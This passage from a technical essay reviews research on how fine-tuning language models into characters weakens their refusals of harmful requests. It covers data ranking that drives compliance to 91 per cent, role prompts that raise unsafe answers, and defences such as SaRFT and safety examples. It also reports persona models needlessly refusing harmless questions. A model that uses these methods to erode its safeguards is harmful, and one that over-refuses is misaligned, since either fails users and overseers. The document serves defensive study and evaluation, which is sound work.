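Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a refusal, and $g_i$ is the direction of change in the weights $\theta$ that most quickly makes that refusal more likely. The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$ measures sensitivity along the most sensitive direction. The leading directions accounted for 49 per cent of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. Refusing seems to depend on a narrower set of weights than answering science questions.

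After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the final layer's second feed-forward matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that harmless training disrupts a narrow pathway, near the output, that normally turns recognition of harm into a refusal.

Part of the increase may be a result of refusals becoming less likely, rather than a cause. The gradient on a target token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so refusals produce larger gradients once they are less likely. That would not explain why the increase was concentrated in the last layers.

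The researchers also copied the original model's activity into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing, but that layer feeds directly into the token scores, so copying it would transfer almost any difference between two models. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it means the later layers were undoing a signal that favoured refusal.

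The best evidence that the model still recognises harm is how easily refusals come back. In one Llama model that had received extra safety training, harmful answers rose to 59.6 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Making every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate to 2.1 per cent without changing the weights. In another Llama model, with much less safety training, the same method lowered the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent. Training on just ten examples of refusals, which could hardly have taught a model from scratch what is dangerous, brought the rate down to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 refusals were enough.

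The two groups agree that the model mostly still recognises harmful requests but responds to them differently, and they disagree about how much the choice of training examples matters. Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by how far each would push the model towards compliance. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 91 per cent of the DirectHarm4 requests after training on the 1,000 highest-ranked Dolly examples, and to 2 per cent after training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked, which was lower than before any training. Guo and colleagues used gradients to pick the examples that should interfere least with safety, and still got harmful answers more than half the time. The two results could both be right, because Guo's group used a different ranking and trained all the weights, while Zhang's group used LoRA.

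### The effect of the character itself

These mechanisms explain why a persona model might lose refusals even if its corpus is dull and kind, but not why the Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger models differed so much after the same training. If general damage were the only cause, their refusal rates should have fallen by similar amounts.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the same questions with ordinary answers, so we don't know how much of the loss of refusals came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the characters. That part may have been small, because Queen Catherine's refusal rate of 94.0 per cent was close to the untrained model's average. But her dutiful character may have offset some of the damage from fine-tuning.

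*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers used questions about Singapore with GPT-4's answers, thousands of which contained phrases such as "as an AI". They simplified the answers and trained models on them with and without these phrases, in some versions adding an instruction to act as a tourist guide. The table shows the share of 5,000 harmful questions that received an unsafe answer.

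| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| "As an AI" phrases kept | 3.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
| Phrases kept, guide role added | 4.5% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Phrases removed | 39.3% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| Phrases removed, guide role added | 64.2% | 32.8% | 6.4% |

Once the AI phrases were gone, one line about being a tourist guide raised Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers by 25 points. The role itself is harmless, so it probably had this effect by moving the model away from the assistant that had learned to refuse. This fits the persona selection account, in which refusing is part of the Assistant's character. But the role made almost no difference to Qwen and made Mistral slightly safer, so we can't assume the effect would be as large in other models as it was in Llama 3.

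A prompt can also isolate a character without changing the weights. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models prompted with a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one. They also refused more harmless requests. Over a long conversation, their refusals of harmful requests rose towards the normal level, but in conversations about the persona, their refusals of harmless requests rose too.

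A character can also make a model safer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes training a deliberately safe role into a model's weights as a defence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that training on statements about personality, with no examples of harmful requests, improved safety. In the one published example, the sarcastic and poetic assistants in Open Character Training still declined to help someone buy steroids.

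A persona project therefore faces two separate risks, one from the persona's character and one from the fine-tuning itself. The museum's guide is kind and law-abiding, so her character should be a smaller problem than Gaston's, but training on a few hundred of her answers could still weaken refusals, as training on Alpaca does. Her corpus may even be worse than average, because Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers were more likely to cause this damage, and visitors ask many such questions.

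### SaRFT, a penalty that depends on the character

Zhao and colleagues designed a protection called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT). It looks for the training answers most likely to weaken refusals in a particular character, then limits how much the model can change on those answers.

To find them, SaRFT gives the original model two different prompts. The first contains the character's name and profile and asks for the character's speaking style. The second adds instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For each training answer $y$ to a question $x$, the software computes two scores:

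$$s_{\text{role}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{role}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The probability $p_{\text{role}}$ comes from the model with the first prompt, $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ from the model with the second, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the model with neither. SaRFT flags the answer if its unsafe score is higher than its role score.

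Suppose one of Gaston's training answers is "Rules are for weaklings!" The role prompt makes it 20 times as probable as without a prompt, and the unsafe prompt makes it 50 times as probable. The scores are log 20, or 3.00, and log 50, or 3.91, so SaRFT flags the answer. Since $p_{\text{ref}}$ appears in both scores, it cancels, and the test depends only on which prompt makes the answer more likely.

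The model then trains on the whole corpus, with an extra term for the flagged set $D_h$:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{D_h} D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The extra term is the KL divergence of the model in training, $p_\theta$, from the original on the flagged answers, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. This resembles the self-distillation that protected old facts, except that it covers only part of the corpus. SaRFT flagged about 41 per cent of Gaston's answers and 20 per cent of Hawking's.

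When all the weights were trained, SaRFT raised Llama's average refusal rate from 73.0 per cent under plain SFT to 87.1 per cent. Qwen's rose from 81.3 to 92.0 and Gemma's from 91.4 to 95.2. The role-play scores hardly changed. With LoRA, SaRFT kept refusal rates within about 1.5 points of the original models' rates, but its gain in role-play score was 14 to 20 per cent smaller than plain SFT's.

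Much of the protection comes from the penalty rather than the careful selection of answers. When the researchers penalized randomly chosen answers instead, Llama still refused 82.9 per cent of harmful requests, so about 10 of the 14 points that SaRFT gained over plain SFT didn't depend on selecting the right answers to penalize. The researchers also set $\lambda$ separately for each character and model, at values from 0 (plain SFT) to 1, and anyone who uses the method has to repeat that tuning.

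Villains probably lose more of their voice than the average suggests. Hawking's flagged answers contained few signs of his character, so holding the model back on them loses little. Gaston's flagged answers were his more abrasive and exaggerated ones, which also sound the most like him. A score based on shared words might not reflect this loss.

### Choosing and adding examples

A simpler protection is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. Zhao and colleagues compared this with SaRFT and with SEAL, a method that trains a separate program to favour safe, high-quality examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3 with LoRA.

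| Method | Refusal rate | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 95.1% | 21.5 |
| Plain SFT | 83.3% | 27.6 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 86.6% | 27.4 |
| SEAL | 93.8% | 24.2 |
| SaRFT | 93.6% | 26.4 |

Mixing in safety examples barely reduced role-play performance but restored only a few of the lost refusals, and on Gemma it made refusals slightly rarer than plain SFT did. This seems inconsistent with Guo's result that ten examples restore refusals completely. The order may matter, because Guo's group added the examples after the harmless training. Dang and colleagues had recovered old facts in a similar way, by putting familiar facts at the end.

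The safety examples also have to resemble users' requests. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained models on school mathematics and added safety examples in the style of the usual test sets. Harmful answers on those sets nearly vanished. But when the researchers wrote 100 requests that combined a mathematics problem with something harmful, the fine-tuned model often answered them, although the original model had declined almost all. A museum would therefore need examples that refuse harmful requests its own visitors might make, such as how to extract arsenic from the Victorian flypaper in case twelve.

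These refusals should be in the guide's voice. If every safety example uses the standard assistant's apology, the model may learn to drop the persona whenever it declines. Cheung and Yang show that a model can refuse and still be warm. They used GPT-4o to rewrite users' messages as sceptical and blunt, and the answers as warm and calming. Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety lost in generic warmth training, but the models did not become warmer than before training. Rewriting both made all four models safer and warmer than they were originally.

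The opposite approach is to remove risky examples. Zhang and colleagues dropped the fifth of each dataset that would push a model furthest towards compliance. On Llama 3.1 trained on Alpaca, this cut harmful answers on DirectHarm4 from 61.8 to 32.5 per cent, still about three times the original model's 11.0 per cent. They didn't measure the effect on style. In a persona corpus, the answers that score highest for compliance could well be the most eager ("Of course, my dears, come along!"), and removing a fifth of a small corpus might remove some of its best lines.

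### Reminding the model that it is an AI

The results from Li and colleagues suggest that keeping statements such as "as an AI" in the training answers is an easy way to limit unsafe answers. On Llama 3, 3 per cent of answers were unsafe when these statements were kept, compared with 39 per cent when they were removed. Such phrases usually introduce a statement that the model can't do something or lacks information, so the examples may have protected refusals by continuing to train the model to decline, rather than by preserving its identity as an AI.

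Li and colleagues warn that too many disclaimers make answers wordy and less useful, and a guide who mentions being a language model in every other sentence no longer sounds like her character. The museum's training data could include perhaps a few dozen answers in which a visitor asks whether the guide is real and she cheerfully admits to being a computer program, though no experiment has established how many would be enough.

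They also found that rewriting answers as lists usually preserved safety. On a set of medical questions, this lowered the share of unsafe answers Llama 3 gave after training from 15.3 to 4.5 per cent. The method is nearly useless for a persona, because almost nobody talks in lists.

### Changing the prompt after training

Many developers put a safety prompt before every conversation, telling the model to be helpful but to avoid harm. Lyu and colleagues found that using the same prompt in training can backfire. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics with and without such a prompt, then tested each version both ways.

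With the safety prompt in both training and testing, harmful answers on DirectHarm4 rose from 0 to 18.1 per cent. With the prompt in neither, the rate was 11.0 per cent. Training without the prompt and adding it only afterwards gave the best result, 1.1 per cent. Fine-tuning probably ties the more compliant behaviour to the prompt format used in training, so adding a prompt that was absent from training still triggers the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

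The mathematics score was 30.0 per cent with this method, compared with 33.4 when training and testing both left out the prompt. The untrained model had scored 20.3, so adding the prompt reduced the gain by about a quarter. A voice might fade in the same way, since the model also learns it in the training format. A museum could check this in an afternoon by comparing the guide's answers with and without the added prompt. The experiment is old, and the method may work differently on recent models.

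### Limiting updates by estimated risk

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of the penalty during training according to how dangerous each batch of examples looks. Their loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta_t\, L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

The risk estimate $s_t$ lies between 0 and 1. It comes from another language model that scores the answers, or from a simple classifier applied to the original model's internal activity before it generates any text. $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises distance from the original model. If, for illustration, the penalty's weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, it is 0.14 for a batch with a risk of 0.05 and 0.82 for a batch with a risk of 0.9.

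The tests mainly used deliberately harmful data. After 20 passes of plain SFT through 300 harmful examples, five models gave harmful answers 96 to 97 per cent of the time. The adaptive penalty kept the rate between 2 and 9 per cent, a modest improvement on the 4 to 14 per cent achieved with a fixed penalty.

The method would give a gentle persona like the guide little protection against the general loss of refusals that harmless data cause. Her answers look harmless, so the risk estimate would stay near zero and the penalty near its minimum, leaving the model free to learn her voice. Raising the minimum would better protect refusals but would also hold back the voice. For Gaston, the risk estimate would be high on his most menacing lines, so the penalty would flatten those lines most. Goel and colleagues report that models stayed competitive on ordinary tasks, but that doesn't show how they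 would sound.

### What a refusal rate misses

All these comparisons rely on fixed lists of harmful requests, and there are good reasons to distrust them as a measure of safety.

A refusal and a safe answer are different things. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer "explicitly rejects the user question". When asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, the original Llama explained that bleach can kill and told the user to call the emergency services if anyone had swallowed it. This is a good answer, but it doesn't reject the question. Gaston, after plain SFT, laughed and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston, which is unhelpful but wouldn't help a poisoner either. Some of the villains' lost refusals may be nonsense like this instead of usable instructions.

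The opposite mistake also occurs. Cheung and Yang give an example of what they call a warm refusal, in response to a request for instructions on torture. The model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if the user explains further. Their automatic scoring looked for signs of refusal, so it can count a reply like this as a refusal even though the model has declined nothing.

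Results also depend on which list of requests the tester uses. After the mathematics training without a safety prompt, the Llama 2 model in Lyu's experiment gave harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of the requests in AdvBench and 11.0 per cent of those in DirectHarm4. A developer who tested only with AdvBench would have found almost nothing wrong. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score on both lists.

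Some harm involves no request that a model could refuse. Zhao and colleagues mention a 14-year-old boy who had become obsessed with a chatbot character before his suicide, but note that no definitive evidence links the two. Testing a character with one-line requests for bombs and malware doesn't show how it would behave over months of conversation with a lonely teenager.

These objections mean that a refusal rate can't show that a model is safe, but they matter much less when the rate is used to detect change. If a model's refusal rate falls from 98 per cent before training to 75 per cent after, with the same questions and judge, then the training has changed something about how the model handles dangerous requests, even if jokes account for some of the difference. An unchanged rate is less informative, because the model's handling of these requests can change a good deal without affecting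 the rate.

### Testing before and after persona training

To find out what caused a loss of refusals, the museum needs a control model, as it did for the dated words. This time it could train the control on the guide's corpus after an editor has rewritten every answer in plain wording with the same content. In an invented example, the original model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, the control 93 and the guide 85. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 5 points of the loss and the guide's manner for another 8. The first loss calls for gentler training or safety examples at the end, and the second calls for re-examining what the corpus teaches the model about the guide's character. Here too, each model needs several training runs.

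The judge should rate how much an answer would actually help someone cause harm, and record separately whether the answer is a refusal. A person should read a sample of the answers, especially the funny ones. The museum should also ask harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill the moths in a tapestry or how a duelling pistol works, because a useful guide has to answer them. In *Persistent Personas?*, needless refusals were especially common for questions about public figures and fictional characters, which make up much of a museum guide's work.

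The test questions should include several published lists and a new set written for the museum, with harmful requests phrased the way its visitors usually ask questions. Testers should use exactly the same prompt the model will have when visitors talk to it, and ask the questions again after ten or twenty turns of friendly conversation. Some test conversations should include a visitor who is distressed, or who says she is twelve, but no forbidden request.

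The same round of tests should cover the guide's voice. Otherwise the museum might choose a protection that restores every refusal by turning her back into the standard assistant. Judges could read her refusals and her answers to ordinary questions, with and without each protection, and say which sound like her.
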